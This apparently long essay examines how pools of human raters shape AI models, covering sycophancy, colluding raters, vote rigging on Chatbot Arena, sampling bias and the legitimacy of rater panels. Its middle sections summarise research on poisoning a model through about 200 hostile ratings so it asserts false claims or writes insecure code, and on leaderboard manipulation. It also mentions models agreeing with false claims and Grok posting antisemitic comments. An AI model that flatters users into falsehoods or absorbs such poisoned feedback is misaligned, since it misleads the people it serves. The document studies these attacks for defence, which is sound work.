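If one group chose the agreeable answer 59% of the time and another 55%, detecting the difference would take about 2,400 independent judgments from each. Adding domain experts as a fifth group would show whether knowledge helps where instructions don't. The researchers would then train identical models on equal numbers of judgments from each group and measure how often each model agreed with new false claims and how often it wrongly corrected true ones.

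If the first group did much worse than the second, the problem would be that people were judging their own cause, and a developer could fix much of it by asking other users to judge instead of paying a team. If only the fourth group did well, the improvement would come from the written standard, and paying raters without one would achieve little.

A few weeks later, the researchers would tell the original users which claims had been false and ask them to choose again. If users switched to the correction, that would show their first approval had been an error. If they still chose the agreeable answer, that would be a preference, and the developer would have to decide whether to honour it.

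## Organised capture: how few people can bend each pool?

Users who reward flattery act separately, and their shared weakness for it determines how they skew training, whereas an organised group can choose how to skew it. Madison wanted a representative body large enough to guard against "the cabals of a few", but his legislature had a fixed number of seats. Anyone can join a pool of users, so size alone protects it less.

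### Colluders on a small team

Suppose five members of a team of 40 secretly agree to favour one company's products. If a single randomly assigned rater labels each comparison, the five decide 12.5% of the items. If three raters label each one and the majority wins, the five need at least two of the three places to decide an item. They have that majority in 360 of the 9,880 possible trios, or 3.6% of items.

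But another 30% of trios contain exactly one colluder, who has the casting vote when the other two disagree. OpenAI's contractors disagreed 27.4% of the time. At that rate the five colluders would decide a further 8% of items, or nearly 12% in all, which is hardly better than with single labels. Labelling everything three times therefore works well for clear-cut questions but gives little protection on contested ones.

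A small bloc can also reverse the overall preference on a contested question. If 55% of the honest raters prefer answer A and all five colluders choose B, A's share falls to 48%, and the reward model scores B higher.

A larger panel helps if the number of colluders stays the same. Five colluders among the 111 physicians in Lyu and colleagues' project would have held a majority on about 0.5% of randomly assigned items. Specialisation weakens this protection. If a developer sends heart questions only to its six cardiologists, two colluders among the six would hold a majority on 20% of those questions.

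*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in theory, a single rater who misreports can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group in the worst case. A strategyproof method ensures that no rater can gain by lying, but it must, in effect, either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, it delivers only 1/k of the achievable benefit to k raters, or a fortieth for a team of 40.

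One compromise is to take the median of what the raters seem to value, since a single extreme rater can greatly shift an average. For example, the scores 6, 6, 7, 7 and 100 have an average of 25.2 but a median of 7. Under some extra assumptions, using the median leaves raters little to gain by lying.

The worst case may be rare in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers, and most paid raters probably don't understand this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule when raters can misreport only which answer they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

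### When a pool of millions is small

If users react to 0.1% of messages, the rate for Meta's hearts, a million messages give the developer 1,000 signals. An organised group that adds 200 supplies a sixth of the new total. Meta's training data contained 100,000 hearts, so a group would have had to add 20,000 to reach the same share. A group that cares about only one subject needs far fewer. If 1% of the million messages concern that subject, they produce about ten signals, and 20 coordinated additions would make up two thirds of the signals on it.

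Such a group isn't necessarily dishonest, or a faction in Madison's sense. The #keep4o campaigners, for instance, were open about what they wanted.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a hostile user who could only write prompts and rate the answers. They trained a small open model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions, the model then chose false claims about invented entities up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. In a test with fake financial news, adding 100 hostile ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. Success depended much more on the number of hostile ratings than on their share. If this holds for larger models, collecting more honest feedback won't dilute an attack as much as the arithmetic above implies.

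The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. In pools of up to 5,000 ratings, the model didn't repeat the false claims even when 40% of the ratings were hostile. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were hostile, it repeated the claims 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 hostile ratings in 2,000, the model produced the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions. The researchers suspect that feedback more easily strengthens what a model can already do than teaches it a new fact.

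The model's general test scores barely changed, so a developer that checked only those would have missed the attack. However, Hillel and colleagues trained directly on the ratings without filtering them, while companies such as Meta combine user feedback with other rewards.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Researchers have studied vote manipulation most closely on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where a high ranking is valuable publicity for a developer. The site attracts tens of millions of visitors a month, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

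Three teams simulated attacks on copies of past votes and did not attack the live site. One team worked with the site's developers on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). Min, Pang and colleagues wrote *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), and Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues wrote *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026).

| Study | Existing votes | Manipulated votes | Rise in the ranking |
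|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 1.7 million | 696 | From second to first |
| Same study | 1.7 million | 3,127 | From fifth to first |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | About 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Under 2,000 | 2 to 3 places |
| Same study | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 20 places |

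Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes needed to move a model grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main leaderboard has over five million votes, and 2% of that would be about 100,000. But models just below a cluster of close rivals are much easier to move, which helps explain why a few hundred votes could matter among 1.7 million.

Rankings can make a pool look easier to manipulate than it would be in training, because a few hundred votes can swap two nearly tied models while hardly changing the gap between their scores.

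Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the top model. On MT-bench, which uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions, it took removing 92 of 3,355. They suggest that the experts and the questions made MT-bench more robust. But the experts may have contributed little, because MT-bench was also fairly robust with an AI judge (40 of 2,400). Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball results also changed the top NBA team, although no rater judged those games. Robustness seems to depend heavily on how close the leading contestants are.

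Several defences helped in these studies:

- **Logins and limits on use.** The 696 votes that moved a model from second to first required about 45,000 visits to the voting page, because the site picks models at random. Without defences, the team put the cost of an attack at about $440. Making each account harder to obtain and limiting its activity raises that cost.
- **Blocking repetitive voters.** This removed 80% of the gain from one crude strategy that Min and colleagues tested.
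- **Discarding improbable votes.** Min and colleagues' better strategies still gained six or seven places.
- **Weighting groups of prompts evenly.** Fleisig and colleagues propose this because even honest votes can distort a ranking if they cluster in one language or subject.

As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only partly reassuring, because the most careful attackers would be the hardest to notice.

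Developers can also rise in the rankings without manipulating votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated a developer entering near-identical copies of its model and counting only the best result. Some models rose seven or more places with a single copy.

### Capture from above

A developer can influence paid raters' results in a similar way, by choosing which answers they compare. In the earlier Borda example, the developer could have put answer A first by leaving out answer C, without any rater changing their mind. The developer also chooses the raters, writes their instructions and can dismiss them.

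The best-documented case of political instructions comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which calls its raters tutors. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, published in February 2025, drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. In a training document, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" when working on its chatbot, Grok. According to theprattperspective's summary in *Grok AI*, tutors also learned that Grok should answer "a hard yes" when asked whether racism against white people is possible. One worker thought they were training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

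Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke", so xAI could describe its instructions to tutors as correcting a bias. Every developer's instructions favour some values. But Grok's users couldn't know what xAI's instructions were. It's also unclear how much the instructions changed Grok, because measuring the effect would require comparing it with a version trained without them.

Raters who object have little protection. In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 people from its annotation team, according to Business Recorder's *Musk’s xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts that at a third of the team, and the company kept hiring specialist tutors. Google dropped more than 200 contractors who worked on its AI products. Tom's Hardware reports that some heard their project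 was winding down, while others blamed their complaints about pay and conditions. These reports don't show that either company dismissed people for their ratings, but raters who depend on a developer for work have a reason to give it the answers it wants.

Many raters work for outside vendors, and one vendor may serve several competing developers. Scale AI worked for Google, Meta and xAI, and kept project files for all three in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Anyone with the link could open the files and edit some of them. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. An intruder at a shared vendor could therefore influence several companies' models at once.

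Vendors also depend on their customers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes another vendor whose growth comes from a few large customers, which makes it harder for the vendor to refuse their instructions. These examples don't show how concentrated the whole industry is.

Vendors don't always know who is doing the work, or whether a person is doing it. Scale AI was supposed to staff "Bulba Experts", a programme for Google, with authorities in relevant fields. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the programme with spam, including gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes", and that many of them still got paid. The documents don't show how common this is today.

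AI-written ratings can have the same effect as collusion. If five of 40 raters paste their work into the same chatbot and all get the same verdict, they vote as a bloc without coordinating. They would decide 12.5% of singly labelled items, the same share as the colluders. Checking whether raters are consistent might not catch them either, since a chatbot may well repeat its verdict.

### Who would notice?

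Developers want to catch manipulation by users and are well placed to do so, because they can see when accounts were created, how often they vote and whether they act together. Outsiders can check for manipulation only when a company publishes its votes, as Chatbot Arena has done for part of its data. But publishing votes also helps attackers imitate ordinary voters.

To catch colluders on a paid team, a developer needs several raters to label the same items. It can then look for raters who agree with each other unusually often on one subject but at normal rates on others. This pattern might also reflect a sincere minority view. The vendor is the first to screen for AI-written work, though it may lose money by rejecting it.

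Capture from above is hardest for outsiders to detect, because the people responsible for it also hold the records. The public learned of xAI's instructions to tutors through internal documents and employees, and of Google's manuals through a security lapse.

By contrast, xAI published the instructions that Grok receives with each conversation. In July 2025 the company told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported this within days. After Grok posted antisemitic comments, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) could also quote a new line about "politically incorrect" claims. Publishing rater instructions would allow similar scrutiny, though outsiders would still have to trust that raters received the published version.

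So far, the documented problems come mostly from paid pools, while the evidence about organised users comes mostly from simulations. This doesn't prove that user feedback is safer, because outsiders can rarely inspect it. On present evidence, a pool of users is easier for outsiders to enter than a trained team, but harder for developers to steer.

Researchers could rank the pools properly by giving hired attackers the same budget against each one, with the developer's usual defences running. The attackers would try to change a model's answers about a harmless invented product, and researchers would record how much the answers changed and whether the developer noticed. Comparing by budget is better than comparing by headcount, because opening 200 user accounts may cost less than getting one person hired as a physician.

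Capture from above needs a separate test. Developers could secretly give some paid teams slanted instructions, then ask independent auditors to identify those teams from their ratings alone. The result would show whether access to ratings is enough to expose a slant or auditors also need to see the instructions.

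## Who is missing from each pool, and what a random sample would add

Even if nobody cheats, a pool of raters can misrepresent what the public thinks. Most people never rate an answer, and those who do may have different opinions from the rest. More ratings don't help if they keep coming from the same kinds of people.

### A million ratings worth forty

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) how large this error can be. When a sample's average is used to estimate the average of a whole population, it misses by exactly

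error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that responds, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, a measure of its spread. For a yes-or-no question, σ is at most 0.5. ρ (rho) is the correlation across the whole population between responding and holding the opinion. If people who like an answer are more likely to rate it, ρ is positive and the ratings are too favourable. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero because who responds depends only on chance.

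The equation needs no statistical assumptions, but it requires people's recorded answers to be true. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings aren't real preferences, a problem that better sampling can't fix.

Meng applied the equation to the 2016 American presidential election. He guessed that all the late polls together had reached at most 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large online survey that he could check against the result, he estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. With that ρ, 2.3 million self-selected answers are only as accurate as about 400 from a random sample. A small difference in response rates is enough to cause this. If 1.05% of other voters respond but only 0.95% of Trump's do, Trump appears to trail 47.5% to 52.5% in a tied race. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which people with more data become surer of a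 wrong answer.

Now suppose a chatbot sends a billion messages and users rate a million of them, about the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts. Users actually approve of half the messages, but they are more likely to rate the ones they like, so ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.001, σ is 0.5, and

error = 0.005 × √999 × 0.5 ≈ 0.079

The ratings would show 58% approval instead of 50%. A random sample of 40 messages would be about as accurate, since its standard error is 0.5/√40, or about 8 percentage points. Yet the usual formula would give the million ratings a margin of error of only 0.1 percentage points.

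### How much depends on ρ

The ρ of 0.005 in this example is an assumption borrowed from an election. A developer can't calculate ρ from its ratings, because they contain no information about unrated messages.

The possible range of ρ also depends on f. If users rate one message in a thousand and true approval is 50%, ρ can't exceed about 0.032, and at that value every rating would be favourable. A ρ of 0.005 is about a sixth of that maximum and means that users rate messages they like 38% more often than messages they dislike. In Meng's election example, where f was ten times larger, the same ρ meant a difference of about 10%.

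This difference in response rates is easier to picture than ρ. When true approval is 50% and few people respond, it determines the error:

| How much more often users rate messages they like | Approval among raters | Error | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 52.5% | 2.5 points | 400 |
| About 38% | 58% | 8 points | 40 |
| Twice as often | 67% | 17 points | 9 |
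| Three times as often | 75% | 25 points | 4 |

A developer would need outside evidence to know which row applies to its product. The error could also run in the opposite direction if annoyed users are more likely to click than satisfied ones.

The error matters less when a developer only wants to know which of two models people prefer. Suppose users approve of 50% of one model's answers and 55% of another's, and for both models they rate the answers they like 38% more often than the ones they don't. The ratings would show approval of about 58% and 63%, so nearly all of the five-point difference would remain.

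But a new model can also change who responds. Suppose two models satisfy the same share of users, but one has a warmer tone that makes satisfied users twice as likely to rate it as dissatisfied ones. Its approval among raters would be 67% instead of 58%.

### Surveys that researchers could check

Researchers can measure ρ when they know the true answer, as they did for COVID-19 vaccination. In early 2021, about 250,000 American Facebook users a week answered a survey that asked whether they had been vaccinated. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the answers with official figures in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. By April, an estimate from a week's responses was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people, according to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers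 say* (2021). A poll of 1,000 people, whose organisers had worked hard to make it representative and gave tablets to people who weren't online, came close to the official figures.

The same Facebook survey was less accurate in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* that it overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points. Its 25,000 weekly responses typically gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of two people.

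Facebook had tried to correct the Indian sample by giving more weight to groups with too few respondents. This reduced the share of men from 84% to 66%, still well above the 52% in the census. The weights didn't account for education, and 74% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. A developer could weight its users' ratings the same way, but only by traits it knows about. Weighting by age won't help if the people who rate are unusually lonely or fond of the chatbot.

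Yang and colleagues also found that the survey was more useful for measuring changes over time and differences between men and women, because some of the bias cancelled out. This supports using ratings to compare models, as long as the same kinds of people rate each one.

Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample either. An Indian telephone survey that used it reached about 2,700 people a week, but its estimates were still off by 14 points on average, which made them about as accurate as estimates from nine truly random responses. Yang and colleagues suspect that the people who didn't respond differed in ways that weighting couldn't correct. A developer that invited random users to rate answers would face the same problem, and would have to pay or remind the reluctant ones.

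If 1,000 messages were chosen at random and every one received a rating, the margin of error would be about 3 points, small enough to reveal an 8-point error in the million ordinary ratings. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests. If the developer weighted the two sources by their accuracy, the thousand random ratings would receive about 96% of the weight in the combined estimate.

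### Why hiring more people may not help

A hired team is unrepresentative if the developer hires from a group whose opinions differ from the public's. Suppose 60% of that group likes an answer that 50% of the public likes. A team of 40 from the group would typically be off by 12.6 points, from this gap and chance combined. A team of 400 would typically be off by 10.3 points, and hiring more people from the group would never bring the typical error below 10. A random sample of just 25 members of the public would typically be off by 10 points.

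None of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey was 65 or older. Volunteers can be even less representative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers contributed training data in 35 languages. Their median age was 26, and 89.1% were men.

Whether it matters who is missing depends on what the raters are for. Coyne notes that concerns about representation are misplaced if raters only extend the designers' own judgment. Representation also matters little when a question has a correct answer that few people know. A random sample of the public would judge drug doses poorly, but it would show better than 111 physicians could how blunt people want medical advice to be.

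### Recruiting people to match the population

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to collect ratings from a much wider range of people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including American and British samples that they tried to match to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. In late 2023 the participants talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, for a total of about £16,000, so the cost of recruiting widely need not deter a large developer.

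The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the matched samples, as well as groups of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. Each group picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers looked at how other people had rated that model.

In the American sample, smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Groups of men also made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of white people seemed to choose better than mixed groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white, a difference that a developer would have missed by looking only at average satisfaction.

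No model suited most people. When Americans compared answers from four models, they chose the most popular model's answer at most 45% of the time. Even a perfectly representative group would disappoint many people if it could choose only one model.

PRISM's participants were not a random sample of humanity. They all spoke English and found the work through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and white, Western and educated people were over-represented. The models in the study are long out of date, but this doesn't affect the lesson about sampling.

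Random samples can also miss small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 100 will contain two of its members on average and none 13% of the time. Coyne therefore distinguishes a diverse pool from a representative one, whose make-up roughly matches the population's. A developer can have both by recruiting extra people from small groups, then giving each of them less weight when estimating the public's overall opinion.

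Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used this approach with 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. They recruited similar numbers from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, had people compare 28 models in pairs, and weighted the results to match the census. Opinions differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among Britons aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 or over.

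These shifts may look larger than the disagreements behind them, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a small difference in opinion could move a model several places. Petrova and colleagues also work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and benefits if developers decide they need samples like these.

### When raters have nothing suitable to choose

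Even well-chosen raters can pick only from the answers the developer shows them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* while developing Community Alignment, the dataset whose annotators showed little preference for agreeable answers.

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations, with four possible answers to each. Two answers reflected opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's usual answer. Most requests contrasted either religious and traditional values with secular ones, or economic and physical security with self-expression. In every country, people's preferences varied widely on both contrasts.

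The researchers then put the same requests to 21 language models. In English, all the models favoured secular values and self-expression, and their range of answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. The researchers had chosen the answers to reflect opposing values and measured only these two contrasts, so the figure doesn't show that the other 59% dislike chatbots.

But the lack of variety is a problem for training, because developers often generate the candidate answers by running the same model several times. Across the 21 models, only 15% of sets of four answers included one with traditional values. A religious rater who sees four secular answers can only pick the least unsuitable one, so the reward model learns little about what that person wanted.

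Recruiting a wider range of raters doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's requests and had an AI judge choose answers according to a particular set of values, as a perfectly consistent rater might. Models trained on these choices hardly moved towards those values, even when the candidate answers came from 21 different models. They then asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". On the everyday requests, this raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. When they did the same for PRISM's requests, the trained models expressed the chosen values better than the originals about 70 to 90% of the time. The AI judge also scored this test, so the result shows that models can learn values from varied answers, but not that human raters would be equally consistent.

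Meta used such varied answers in its Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker dataset has 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people. Meta hired its annotators through a data-labelling platform rather than drawing them from the YouGov samples, and a subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

Even the YouGov samples may differ from the public in ways that demographics don't capture. YouGov also ran the election survey from which Meng estimated his ρ of −0.005. Most of the respondents in that survey had opted in to online panels.

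Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools might reduce sycophancy. Community Alignment's annotators did value agreement less, but the variety of answers or the way Meta presented the task could equally explain this.

### Does changing the raters change the model?

Changing the mix of raters matters only if the groups disagree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters to choose the better action in various situations, with ten people judging each one. On average, all the recorded demographic groups favoured particular traits at similar rates. On questions like these, a developer might gain little by replacing young raters with old ones.

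Where groups disagree, the effect on a trained model can be real but small. Ali and colleagues measured differences of 3 to 5 percentage points, and only in the quality that people had rated. Training on women's ratings of toxicity made a model less toxic than training on men's did, but didn't noticeably change its emotional awareness.

How they combined ratings made a bigger difference. Most answers had about three raters, who disagreed about 85% of the time. Compared with an untrained model, toxicity fell by 24.2 points when they kept every rating, 15.8 when they took a majority vote, and 3.9 when they used only unanimous ratings. The 8.4-point gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was more than twice the effect of replacing men's ratings with women's.

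Averaging the ratings into a single score per answer reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, nearly as much as keeping every rating. The extra training data from keeping every rating is therefore probably not the main reason it worked better. The rating of the one person in three who found an answer offensive still affects an average, but not a majority vote. A developer could recruit a representative pool and still lose much of the benefit by combining its ratings with a majority vote.

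*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that how closely a reward model matched people's opinions depended most on which model it was, but that different models tended to favour the same social groups.

Training can also exaggerate an imbalance among raters. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They used several methods to train three small open models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying each group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered in training, every model leaned further towards the group that supplied more of the answers than its training data did. On other questions, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. The exaggeration was weakest when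 training ended with reinforcement learning, and it largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

This roughly matches the idealised arithmetic, in which a 70 to 30 split among raters can become 69 to 1 in the model's answers. But Liu and colleagues used survey answers rather than live ratings, and treated each group as if every member agreed with the majority. Real groups overlap in their views, so changing the proportions of real raters should have a smaller effect.

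They also tried to undo a model's political lean with further training. When the model imitated example answers, a roughly even mixture of opinions from both sides was enough. When it learned from preferences between answers, an even mixture left it close to where it had started, and undoing a strong lean took a clear majority of opinions from the other side. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't remove the lean with any mixture. A developer that wants its model to reflect the public therefore has to test the finished model's answers on a representative sample of people, even if its raters are balanced.

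## What gives raters the right to decide

A model can match public opinion even if the public has no say in how it behaves. A developer could survey people, train the model to match their views, and still be free to ignore them next year. The comparison with Madison is weakest here because his representatives were elected and could lose their seats at the next election. Developers hire their raters or collect feedback from whichever users give it, and the public can't vote either group out.

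*Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation* (Brown, 2006) divides democratic representation into five elements: authorization, accountability, expertise, participation and resemblance. Brown argues that no single institution needs all five, as long as the whole political system supplies them. Pools of raters can supply the last three. Physicians bring expertise, users participate, and a representative sample resembles the public.

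Authorization and accountability are harder to establish. Brown lists three ways a democracy authorizes someone to act for others: voters elect them, elected officials appoint them, or a profession certifies them. A licensed physician is certified by her profession, which is a good reason to trust her about a drug dose but gives her no special standing to decide whether a chatbot should argue about abortion. A contract rater has none of these three kinds of authorization and answers only to the company that can dismiss him.

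### Three roles for a rater

Coyne argues that a rater's standing depends on the job the developer wants done. He distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Raters stand in for the designers, who can simply overrule them.
- **Evidence.** Raters help the designers find something out, either a fact or what a community believes. Designers who ignored good evidence would be acting irrationally.
- **Authority.** Raters decide on the public's behalf, as a "mini-legislature". Their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers still disagree with it.

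Representatives get their authority from the people they represent, unlike experts, whose opinions count because of what they know. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have a representative's authority, but a group could if the developer chose its members randomly or representatively and agreed to be bound by their decisions. Coyne points out that governments do something similar when they create independent agencies to make decisions at arm's length or to supervise the government itself, in answer to the objection that a company can't be bound by a process it set up.

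Each role requires a different design:

| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels or with each other | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | See whether raters agree | A single verdict is usually enough |
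| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Agreement is a poor test, because people really do differ | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Agreement is a poor test here too | Majority rule is a starting point, but needs a moral defence |

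Developers can combine some of these roles. A jury serves as both evidence and authority, since people accept its verdict partly because it tends to find the truth and partly because its members are randomly chosen citizens. But Coyne calls combining authority with extension "flatly inconsistent", because representatives must be free to disagree with the designers.

Screening raters can change the outcome of their vote. Suppose 60% of the public wants a chatbot to answer a certain kind of political question and 40% agrees with the developer that it should refuse. The developer tests candidates for agreement with its own staff, and 80% of those who favour refusal pass, along with 30% of the others. The people who pass then favour refusal by 64% to 36%, since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The developer could let this team vote freely, count every vote honestly and still get the answer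 it wanted. Matching the team to the census by age and sex wouldn't correct this.

OpenAI's screening of the InstructGPT contractors doesn't have this problem, because their job was only to extend the researchers' judgment. But Coyne finds some confusion of roles in that project. OpenAI asked contractors to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or the community's standards. He suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters so often disagree. A developer could test this cheaply by giving the same answers to three similar groups of raters and telling each group to apply a different one of these standards.

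### Claiming backing while keeping control

A developer may say that experts or the public shaped its model even though the developer made the important decisions itself. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". If the model later harms someone, part of the blame seems to fall on the people the developer consulted, although they had no power to prevent the harm.

Suppose a developer consults 200 physicians, rejects half of their objections and announces that 200 physicians helped build the model. The statement is true, but a patient could easily take it to mean that the physicians approved the result. To judge such a claim, outsiders need to know what the physicians asked for, what the developer refused and who made the final decision.

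Brown describes a remedy in which some citizen panels made symbolic "contracts" with lawmakers, who had to adopt the panel's recommendations or explain publicly why they rejected them. A developer could sign a similar contract with its raters. The developer would still make the final decision, so the raters still wouldn't have authority in Coyne's sense, but it could no longer reject a recommendation without a public explanation.

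### Whether clicks are votes

User clicks don't meet either of Coyne's conditions for authority, although a company with millions of users might say that those users voted for the model they got. The people who click select themselves, and the company doesn't agree to obey them.

Most users also don't know they are deciding anything. Someone who gives a heart to a chatbot's farewell is probably just being friendly, and has no reason to expect that the chatbot will say goodbye more often to other users as a result. Telling people about the training helps only a little. Copilot users who don't opt out of GitHub's training have arguably permitted the use of their data, but they haven't voted on how the product should treat everybody else.

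If the developer treats clicks only as evidence, it does no harm that users do not know exactly how their clicks affect the model. Explaining this to them would make them more like voters, but it would also help organised groups manipulate the result.

People who don't use a chatbot can't rate its answers. Brown notes that representatives are arguably accountable not only to their voters but also to their "moral constituents", people who are significantly affected by their decisions but have no vote or little influence, such as foreigners, disadvantaged groups and future generations. A chatbot has many moral constituents. If it drafts a cruel message to a user's former partner, the user can give it a thumbs-up, but the recipient would have no say even if every user rated every answer. A random sample of the whole population would at least include some people who don't use chatbots.

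### Fishkin's deliberating sample

The political scientist James Fishkin has proposed a way to join the filter and the mirror. In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (Fishkin, 2019), he shares Madison's view that public opinion needs refining, but thinks elected legislators now do this badly because party discipline rarely leaves them free to deliberate. He would give the job to a random sample of ordinary citizens. His method, the Deliberative Poll, works as follows:

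1. Organisers survey a random sample of the population.
2. Participants read briefing materials, which a committee with opposing views has checked for balance.
3. They discuss the issue in small groups, with moderators who hide their own opinions, and question experts who disagree with each other.
4. They answer the survey again.

Around 400 BC, after a disastrous war with Sparta, the Athenians decided that a decree of their Assembly couldn't become law until a randomly chosen body of citizens had heard the arguments for and against it and approved it.

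By 2019, Fishkin and his collaborators had used the method more than 100 times in 28 countries, and participants often changed their minds. In Texas, the share of participants willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% over eight polls. In Mongolia, nearly 700 citizens considered changes to the constitution in 2017, and support for a second chamber of parliament fell from 61% to 30%. Mongolian law requires such a poll before parliament can consider an amendment, but parliament still decides. South Korea went further and let a sample of nearly 500 people decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. The group voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish the reactors, and the government complied.

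A developer could ask a panel like this to decide general rules, such as whether a chatbot should write political messages aimed at particular groups of voters. A rater who compares two such messages sees only which is better written. A panel could also hear from experts about what might happen if a campaign sent millions of them.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that giving such panels the power to decide would make a political system less democratic. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017), she argues that the filter and the mirror undermine each other.

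If the reason to obey a panel is that it makes better decisions, there is no obvious reason to fill it with a random sample of citizens. Organisers might do better to choose experts, or to include foreigners with different experience. They might also exclude people with a bias, as courts do when they select juries. If the panel's judgment is better than the public's, it is also unclear why the public should keep voting in elections.

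A panel's members are like everyone else when they arrive, but deliberation changes their views, so their likeness to the public becomes a weaker reason to obey them. Mongolia's panel ended 31 points less favourable to a second chamber than it began, while the rest of the country hadn't heard the discussion. People outside a panel also can't assume that they would have come to agree with its majority. In South Korea, two in five participants voted against the reactors after hearing the same arguments as the rest. Lafont warns that panels could become the "ultimate usurpers" if they claim to speak for the people.

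Lafont also doubts that bypassing the public produces stable decisions. If a panel settles criminal sentencing while everyone else remains uninformed, a politician can still stir up anger about it after the next terrible crime. She therefore favours panels that help the wider public form its own view.

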